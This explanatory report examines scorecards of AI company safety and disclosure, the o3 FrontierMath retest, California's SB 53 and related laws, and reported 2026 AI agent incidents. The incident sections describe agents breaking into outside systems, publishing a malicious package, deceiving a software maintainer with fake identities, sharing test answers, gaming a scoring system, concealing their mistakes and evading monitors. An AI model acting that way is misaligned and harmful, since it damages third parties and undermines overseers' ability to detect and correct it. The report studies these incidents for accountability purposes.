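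The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. In its summary of the latest edition, the institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The index covered seven companies in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), eight in December 2025, and nine in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

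For each edition, the institute's staff choose a set of indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. The latest edition has 37, grouped into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Staff gather company documents, news reports and benchmark results. They also survey each company about practices that companies rarely disclose, such as how models are used internally. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey.

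A panel of outside experts (seven in 2026) then grades each company from A+ to F in the areas they know best. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades. Each expert decides how much each indicator matters, so two experts could agree on all the facts and still give different grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

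| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly listed as Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
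| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

The seven companies in all three editions had an average score of 1.40, then 1.64, then 1.47, so a year of grading brought little lasting improvement. Small changes in the scores mean very little, but a fall of 0.03 was enough to move OpenAI from C+ to C. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then halved within a year, although it never published a safety framework or answered either of the last two surveys. Part of that swing probably came from changes in the grading, because the panel and the indicators changed between editions, and in December the institute began giving the experts an explanation of Chinese regulation.

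### Did companies follow the advice?

Each edition also recommends improvements. Checking whether companies made them is a better test of the index's influence than comparing grades.

| Advice in July 2025 | Situation in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic should publish its whistleblowing policy | It had |
| Google DeepMind should publish its whistleblowing policy | It had shared only some details |
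| Meta should assess risks more thoroughly | It had run more tests, both internal and external |
| xAI should strengthen its draft safety framework | It had published a framework, but nothing in it tied dangerous results to decisions about release |
| Zhipu AI should publish the framework it promised in Seoul | It had not |
| DeepSeek should publish a safety framework | It had not |

The companies that acted may have had other reasons. The institute notes that several published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

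Praise did not keep companies from backsliding either. In July 2025 the institute commended Anthropic for not training its models on users' data, and a month later Anthropic began training on it by default. In the same edition, the institute praised Anthropic for running the only human trials of whether a model helps people with dangerous biological work. In its two later editions, it found no such trial of any company's current flagship model. By July 2026 the panel had also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

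The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, sees more influence than this. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), he said the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and pointed out that more than half of them now answer it. But five companies answered in both December 2025 and July 2026, even though the July index covered one more company. Meta had started answering and xAI had stopped.

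### When companies supply their own marks

In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave its panel a sheet showing how far each company had kept this promise. The institute rated the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as "published & substantially implemented", citing the companies' own survey answers. It described the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as "not clear". Meta had not returned the survey, and the published results show no answer from Google DeepMind to the question about implementation.

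So a company could get the best rating on this item by giving itself that rating. The survey asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" to list what they had not yet done and when they would do it. The published answers from Anthropic and xAI contain no such list.

The sheet also included Z.ai's answer that it had published a framework and was implementing it. Elsewhere in the same edition, the institute states that Z.ai had no published framework. Outsiders could easily check this claim because a published framework would be public. In the next survey, Z.ai answered that it had not published a framework, and the institute corrected its sheet. This is a small example of a self-report becoming accurate after an outsider contradicted it, although Z.ai may have changed its answer for another reason.

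The self-ratings probably had little effect on the overall grades. The Seoul promise was one of ten indicators in one area, and the panel gave xAI's framework only a D+. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", so a company that lies convincingly would score better than one that admits the same fault.

The survey is more useful when it asks about specific events, and some of the answers have been unflattering. In 2026 Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and its release, and that the summary in its model card, a document much like a system card, had not mentioned them. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. In Friesen and Gangadharan's laboratory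 experiment, people also admitted more when they had to answer a direct question.

The institute makes mistakes too. Its 2026 edition repeats Google DeepMind's answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro under OpenAI's name, so readers could think OpenAI had admitted something it hadn't. It also gives OpenAI a C in the tables but a C+ in one sentence.

The index also measures agreement with its publisher. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could reject that policy and still report honestly on its models. Axios adds that several panel members share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. A panel with more varied views might have graded differently,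 though this doesn't make the grades wrong.

### Does repeated scoring raise disclosure?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures only how much developers disclose about their general-purpose models. Developers score one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, such as disclosing the wages they pay to people who prepare their training data.

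| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | 37 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised | 40 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers prepared the other six |

No company did well at first. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the highest scores in 2023 were 47 to 54 and the lowest was 12. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* repeated the exercise six months later and found that the average score was 21 points higher. Much of the gain came from the scoring process, in which companies disclosed information on an average of about 17 indicators that they had not previously made public. In this case, an outsider's questions clearly brought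 out new information, although the two averages are less comparable because the second index included four more companies.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell to 40, which suggests that the improvement did not last. But the researchers had added indicators on how companies acquire data, monitor their models and track their use. If the new indicators were harder to meet, a company could disclose as much as before and get a lower score.

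Four of the 13 companies were also new, which could explain part of the 18-point drop in the average score. If the newcomers averaged 20 points, the other nine must have averaged about 49 to produce the overall average of 40. If those nine had averaged 58 the year before, their scores would have fallen by about 9 points, only half of the overall drop.

New companies can't explain the whole decline, because Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Meta among the seven companies that submitted their own reports, so its drop was not due to a refusal to take part. Mistral was one of the six companies whose reports the researchers prepared, so its score may leave out things it would have disclosed if it had taken part. Scoring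 the 2025 reports on the original indicators would show how much of the decline was real.

Even a clear rise in the index would show only that companies were disclosing more. Like the candour scores for treaty reports, the index doesn't measure accuracy, so a false wage figure could earn the same point as a true one.

### Promises to the White House

A scorecard can also track whether companies keep specific promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole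 team settled the disagreements.

The average was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed about a year after the first companies. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Eleven scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. The second can't be right. If eleven companies scored zero and none of the others scored above two-thirds, the average can be no higher than 21 percent.

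A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason not to describe their security in detail.

Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all 16 belonged to the same government consortium. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got a point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting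 child sexual exploitation there.

### Unpublished work and paperwork

These results support two objections a developer could fairly make. Scorecards miss unpublished work, and they reward companies for producing documents. A company with strong security may score below one that has weak security but publishes more about it.

On the first objection, Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made their promises publicly, so the public may reasonably ask for evidence. Companies can also raise their scores at any time by publishing more. Each security indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. This is a good argument for more disclosure, but a missing document still isn't evidence of bad conduct, so a low score is better treated as a reason to ask the company questions.

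The second objection is harder to answer. Expert judgement helps, because a panel can mark a company down for ignoring a good policy. In 2026 the AI Safety Index's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it, among other attempts to suppress dissent. They knew about this only because it had become public. If a company breaks its own policy and nobody finds out, the panel can't take the breach into account.

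Mistral had a different complaint, telling Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that its customers can add the safeguards they need, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Open weights make it easier for outsiders to run their own tests, and to keep running them after the company has moved on to a newer model. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights which tests Mistral ran before release or what it would consider too dangerous to release. Mistral had also signed the Seoul commitments but had not published the framework it promised, which it could have done without closing its models.

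### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath retest

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 could solve more than 25 percent of them, when no other model could solve more than 2 percent. Within days of o3's release in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research organisation that created FrontierMath, tested the released model and got a score of about 10 percent.

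Both figures may be correct. OpenAI had said in December that it reached 25 percent by letting the model use a lot of computing power, and its chart included a lower score close to Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used better supporting software, and noted that the two tests used different problem sets, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. An OpenAI employee then said that the released o3 differed from the December version because the company had since adjusted it for speed and everyday use.

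The original claim was therefore closer to selective testing than to a false statement. But anyone who remembered "25 percent" and bought access to o3 in April got a model that did much worse in Epoch's test. No scorecard would have revealed this gap, because OpenAI had published a precise result on a named test, the kind of disclosure that earns credit on scorecards.

Epoch could not verify the December figure because it had no access to the December model. It was also not fully independent of OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Despite these ties, Epoch published the lower score.

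### What outsiders measure better, and what they can't measure

Outside tests often examine something the developer barely reported, and most do not repeat the developer's own tests. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at model release to 248 later sources, most by outsiders. They looked at seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

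They scored each evaluation for detail. A subject got 0 if the report did not cover it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

This gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality. Developers got a zero for every subject they left out, whereas the researchers found outside papers by searching for those subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper about bias in language models will cover bias in more detail than a general report on a new model. The scores also measure only how much detail a report gives, so a thoroughly described but badly designed test could get a 3.

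The same scale gives better evidence of change over time, because Reuel and colleagues used it for every year, while the transparency index's indicators changed. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent one. So on at least some subjects, companies did disclose less, even as outsiders scored them more often.

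The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Both comments fit the concern that developers will cut the passages most likely to attract criticism, though ten interviews can't show how common this is.

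Outsiders can make up for some of these omissions by testing public models for bias, although they mostly choose popular models from the United States and China. They cannot find out from a model's answers how much electricity its training used or what its data workers earned. Only 8 percent of developers' reports included anything about such workers, and outsiders had published almost nothing on them either. One developer told the researchers that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, directly affect business results or are required by regulation.

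## Reports of AI agent incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) took unauthorised actions on real websites and company systems, mostly while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing them. Several times, an agent broke into another company's servers, leaving evidence that the developer did not control.

The owners of the affected systems often noticed nothing, so the evidence helped less than one might expect. Still, Hugging Face and several groups of independent researchers exposed activity that OpenAI had not yet disclosed. Anthropic supplied most of the public information about its incidents, but it missed one at first and later withdrew its reassuring explanation of the others.

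### One disclosure leads to another

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, reported a break-in by an AI agent and said it did not yet know which model was responsible. According to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents, which had been working on a cybersecurity test, on 20 July and told the public the next day. In a short investigation published in August, METR found that about 700 agents had taken part.

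OpenAI later added facts that Hugging Face could not have found in its logs. OpenAI's agents had begun leaving each other messages on an internal software service in May. A team at OpenAI noticed problematic behaviour late that month, but the company did not respond adequately. The activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, and agents were exchanging messages there again four days later. The break-in followed on 10 July.

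OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. In the tests, Claude models were supposed to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

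Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Without Anthropic's search, these cases might never have become public.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the next case on 4 August. In tests a week earlier, with internet access deliberately switched on, agents built on models from both companies had taken 19 unsanctioned actions. One agent created fake identities to try to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI also disclosed its own failings. It had misconfigured some of the prompts and had not told that agent to avoid deceiving people.

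### What outsiders found first

In early September Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents had used a German wiki to exchange answers to a timed test. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, had found the activity. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI agent swarm exposes a blind spot in AI containment*, the researchers believed it had gone on for six weeks without OpenAI's knowledge. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more sites.

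The attribution of the agents to OpenAI was less certain than some headlines implied. OODA Loop calls them OpenAI's, Axios writes that people believed they were, and Fortune (2026) writes that OpenAI had "seemingly" built them. Fortune also dates the Hugging Face break-in to August, a month too late. Journalists and volunteers can make mistakes too, but anyone could check these claims against the public wiki and Hugging Face's dated announcement.

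OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI published a reporting framework on 16 September, and the *New York Times* reported six newly disclosed incidents the same day. Nine days later, OpenAI said it had been notifying dozens of third parties. The outside reports probably hastened these disclosures, though OpenAI had two months after the Hugging Face break-in to prepare them.

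OpenAI had also disclosed some misbehaviour without an outside report to prompt it. In July it wrote that during limited, monitored use, an internal model had shown unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's tests had not captured, according to a post quoted by Mowshowitz.

Transluce, an independent research laboratory, built its record from the logs of urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses. As Lemieux and Abouzeid recount, it found agents with ordinary data-collection tasks that looked for security weaknesses when they could not get the data normally. Between 25 May and 21 June, they did this at a university library, a US data site and an Australian government health agency. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce linked two of the three to OpenAI's agents by their targets, tactics and timing.

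Transluce also traced the same pattern of behaviour back to 6 March, and agent activity possibly to November 2025. OpenAI's account of the messages that preceded the Hugging Face break-in starts on 12 May. Transluce could extend the history without OpenAI's permission or help because a third party had kept the logs. But such logs contain only what the agents did on the open web and rarely identify whose agents they were.

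### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to a spam folder (Wilson 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*), so the police had evidence of the incident all along but no reason to look at it.

*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to a separate Fortune story that month.

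Most of those 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. If it took more than two months to find out, it then took less than three weeks to notify the police. The police had good reason to complain about both delays. Better monitoring would have shortened the first, but a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would affect only the second.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out on 9 October, the day the police statement made the news. It lists four categories of behaviour, including "submitting a sensitive form on a real website", and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are fair reasons, but the police statement gave the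 public a much clearer idea of what a "sensitive form" could be.

The two accounts are compatible. A tip in a spam folder does little damage, so "minimal" may accurately describe the impact. The police also complained that the company's model had contacted a murder inquiry and that nobody at the company knew for weeks, which a measure of impact leaves out.

This table lists the main incidents in the order they became public. Lemieux and Abouzeid give no publication date for Transluce's record, so its place in the table is approximate.

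| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10–12 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI identifies its agents, then admits a missed warning in May |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic revises its explanation on 9 September |
| Agents take unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI, 4 August | Anthropic publishes its own analysis on 23 October |
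| Agents exchange answers on a German wiki | Six weeks in summer | Nightingale Collective, early September | Volunteers find more sites |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic, 9 September | METR agrees to investigate it with the other three |
| Agents probe three public data providers | 25 May–21 June | Transluce, by the end of September | Transluce traces the pattern back to March |
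| A Claude model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | The police and Anthropic, 9 October | The police criticise the delay |

### Agreement on the facts, disagreement on the cause

In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the models' behaviour. The models had written in their reasoning that they were inside a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems as well as poor security. The company set out the evidence on 9 September.

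Staff had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing what it could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence without the rest of the exercise, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed.

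In July Anthropic also cited the newest of the three models as grounds for cautious optimism, because that model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. When staff reran the incident, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. Anthropic's original statement was true, but the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic made these corrections before METR began its inquiry, so no reviewer had forced them. But AISI's report had come out in the meantime, describing harmful actions Mythos 5 took in tests where internet access was intentional, which Anthropic could not blame on an accidental connection. Anthropic has also published the full record of the run in which Mythos 5 released the malicious package, so outsiders can judge the new explanation.

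The accounts of the Hugging Face break-in similarly all agree that OpenAI's agents did it but disagree about why. Hugging Face thought an agent was looking for the answers to its test. METR found that agents most often joined out of curiosity about the scoring system, which they hoped to trick. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the right answer but wrote that they also needed to show the expected method, which the scoring system did not check.

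Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but only someone with OpenAI's records could read the agents' reasoning. Even that reasoning is uncertain evidence of motive, as Anthropic's reversal shows. A counter-report based on traces visible to outsiders can therefore establish whether an incident happened, and often when, but it is much less useful for testing a developer's explanation.

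### Why the counts are too low

OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. In one case, a model had been writing itself instructions to conceal its mistakes, and a monitor detected this six weeks later.

Suppose that monitors read a random fifth of all samples and recognise every instance of bad behaviour they read. If something happens in only one sample, they have an 80 percent chance of missing it. If it happens in ten, the chance of missing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Now suppose that they flag 30 samples. The best estimate of the true number is

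30 / 0.2 = 150.

If the monitors recognise only 70 percent of the bad behaviour they read, the estimate rises to 30 / (0.2 × 0.7), or about 214. These figures assume the company chose the samples at random. If it concentrated on the riskiest tasks, the estimates would be too high.

Multiplying OpenAI's two cases by five would be wrong because one case can cover many samples. A monitor that reads one sample in five will probably catch repeated behavior eventually, but it is much more likely to miss a one-time event, which could be a break-in.

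Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models turned out to have internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

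When two searches cover the same ground, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how much both have missed. The first search found three incidents and the second found four, including the same three. If the searches were independent and every incident was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

3 × 4 / 3 = 4,

which would mean that nothing is missing. But these searches were not independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the second one, and both searches relied on AI to read the transcripts. The company also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the systems were simulated. An incident with equally persuasive reasoning could have escaped both searches.

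The victims' counts were incomplete as well. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and other secrets that the company later recovered. OpenAI has said that reviewing its agents' logs will take months.

A count of confirmed incidents is therefore a lower bound on the true number, provided that every incident is real and counted only once. A count for a single company also requires knowing whose agents were involved. The wiki incident may belong on OpenAI's list, but the evidence for that is weaker than for the Hugging Face incident.

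Rates would be more useful than counts, but the published rates are hard to compare. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs (21 percent), which leaves one in 35 runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Anthropic had found that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

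Most of this gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. AISI had switched on internet access in all its runs, whereas Anthropic's total covers every run in which a model could have obtained access, and most of those models may never have been online. AISI also counted actions less serious than break-ins. Readers who saw only Anthropic's figure would think such behaviour was extremely rare, while those who saw only AISI's might expect it in ordinary use, even though the safeguards that AISI had switched off would normally be running there.

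### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says, however, that it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators.

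The wider set of transcripts matters most for honesty. Investigators who saw only the four incidents could judge Anthropic's explanation of them, but could not tell whether there were others. If METR searches the other transcripts with its own methods and finds nothing serious, that will be much better evidence than the same result from a second search by Anthropic.

The eight weeks ended in early November if they began with the announcement. METR had apparently published no findings by early December. Its October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, and its November assessment covered other subjects.

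METR's freedom to publish will matter as much as its access. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for later work.

### Does the most open developer look worst?

Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents, and the developer is the only first-hand source for most of the entries in their table. They attribute every incident on outside systems to OpenAI or Anthropic, except one whose operator was anonymous. Other companies may contain their agents better, or they may search for incidents less and publish less. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it excluded incidents known only from press coverage. In August, for example, Risky Bulletin reported a similar case at Meta.

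Public databases have the same problem. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page dates the Claude Opus 4.7 break-in to 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed it. A plot of these entries over time would partly show when companies chose to disclose incidents.

Suppose one developer's agents cause 10 incidents in a year, and the developer searches thoroughly, finds eight and publishes all eight. Another developer's agents cause 30, but it hardly searches, finds three and publishes all three. Judging by the published counts, the second developer looks less than half as dangerous as the first, although its agents caused three times as many incidents.

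The penalty for openness discourages searching even more than it discourages publishing. A company that hides a known incident risks a scandal if someone exposes it, whereas one that never looked can truthfully say it knew nothing, which is embarrassing but usually less damaging. Legal reporting deadlines do not solve this if they apply only once a company has found something. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact, so it could have remained unaware of the break-ins.

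Yet Anthropic did search, and published the results within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another's. Going second may also have been easier, because Anthropic could compare itself with a company whose incident looked worse. Its July report was candid about what happened but too generous in explaining it. The report listed four differences from OpenAI's case, most of them flattering to Anthropic. Anthropic later withdrew one of them, the claim that the setup was more to blame than the models. Another, the newest model's decision to stop, turned out to mean less than it had seemed.

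Readers could reduce the penalty by paying less attention to the number of incidents and more to how companies found and handled them. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incidents and at least six to find the one from January. It notified the organisations involved in the April incidents within days of finding them. Searching harder for recent incidents can raise a company's count but does not in itself lengthen these delays, although searching old records will turn up some long ones.

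Outsiders can also make it riskier for a company to stay silent, as the Nightingale Collective and Transluce did, but only where agents interact with systems that outsiders can see. The model that wrote itself instructions to conceal its mistakes left no trace on anyone else's servers, so no volunteer could have found the case if OpenAI had not disclosed it. Disclosures of this kind are therefore the easiest for a company to stop making.

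## Disclosure law and proposals for a second report

A company can stop disclosing faults that no outsider could find, unless the law requires it to disclose them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about it. Outsiders can report incidents to the state, but neither the state nor the developer has to respond. Researchers have proposed auditors and resident assessors who would regularly write a second report. One plan for assessors would also have the developer reply in public.

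### What SB 53 requires

The law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the company identifies dangerous abilities, judges whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside reviewers and manages risks from models that its own staff use.

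The developer decides what to promise on each subject and must then keep the promise, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a loose one. This gives developers another reason to be vague. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve this purpose. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, so a developer could presumably report using none. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not.

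SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. "Misleading" could cover a true statement that leaves out a worrying result, but the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It also applies only to risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so it would not cover a false claim about bias or a model's electricity use.

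A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, a large developer must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries and the incident reports are confidential. From 2027 the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

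| Document | Who can read it | How someone could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Compare it with what the developer does |
| Report on a new model | The public, apart from redactions | Retest the released model |
| Report of a critical safety incident | State officials | Report the same incident, if they know about it |
| Summary of risks from internal use | State officials | Probably only with inside knowledge |

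Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the redacted and full versions, as METR did with Anthropic's private and public statements about the pace of its research.

### Employees can get an answer, but outsiders can't

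Because so much of the reporting is confidential, SB 53 depends heavily on employees to challenge what developers report. A developer may not prevent staff who handle critical safety risks from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law, or punish them for doing so. The staff need only reasonable cause to believe it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

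SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. No other provision of the law entitles a critic to an answer, and this one applies only to people who work for the company. These protections do not cover an employee who takes the same information to a newspaper or to a reviewer such as METR.

A member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review those from the public, and it doesn't have to tell the sender what it decided. Someone who thinks a framework or system card is misleading can write to the attorney general, who has no duty to reply either. A treaty body, by contrast, can raise an NGO's evidence with the government and publish its own conclusions.

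The penalties are small. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53's penalty clause, for at most $1 million per violation. Another California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version had set the maximum at $10 million. In the simple model of concealment, suppose that admitting a fault would cost a company $9 million in lost sales and that the fine is the only extra penalty for hiding it. The company does better to hide the fault unless the chance of exposure is at least

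9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

The fine alone would rarely stop a company from hiding information if its sales depend on a model's reputation. Bad publicity, penalties for repeated violations and other laws can add to the deterrent.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and the G7

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists it with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice among the rules that require private periodic reports to regulators. As in California, the developer reports to the state, and outsiders have no formal way to submit a contrary account alongside the developer's.

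Illinois goes further in SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including those on the developer's framework. This guarantees a second examination, but the developer hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before researchers changed the system there.

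The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. They also commit not to retaliate against independent evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules. These evaluators can therefore contradict the developer in public, but the developer doesn't have to reply.

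The AI Act lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain to the EU's AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a serious risk. The office can then demand information from the developer. This is closer to treaty review than anything in SB 53, because an official body can use an outsider's evidence to ask questions that the developer must answer. But an ordinary NGO has no equivalent right to complain under these provisions.

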